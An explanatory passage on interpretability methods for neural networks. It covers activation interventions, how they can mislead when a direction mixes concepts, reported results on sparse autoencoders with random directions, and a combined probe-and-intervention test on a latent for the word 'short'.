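Interventions test whether a direction affects the network's output. The researcher adds the direction to the activations, or removes it, and runs the remaining layers. If the output changes, the later layers respond to that vector, but the vector may combine several concepts. Adding a + 0.6b would change an output that depends only on B, and the researcher might attribute the change to A. Large changes can also produce activations that no real input would cause, much as shuffling produces impossible rows.

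Some intervention tests barely distinguish learned directions from nearly random ones. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with frozen or tightly constrained random directions scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. However, an SAE with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones on a task that required reproducing a specific change in behaviour by editing two latents.

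Combining a probe with an intervention gives stronger evidence. When researchers set the latent for the word "short" to zero, the network's preference for S over other first letters fell sharply. No other latent had a comparable effect. When they first removed from this latent the direction that a probe had found for "begins with S", setting it to zero no longer had this effect. The latent had therefore taken over information about the first letter, and the network was using that information. This evidence covers one latent in one SAE.
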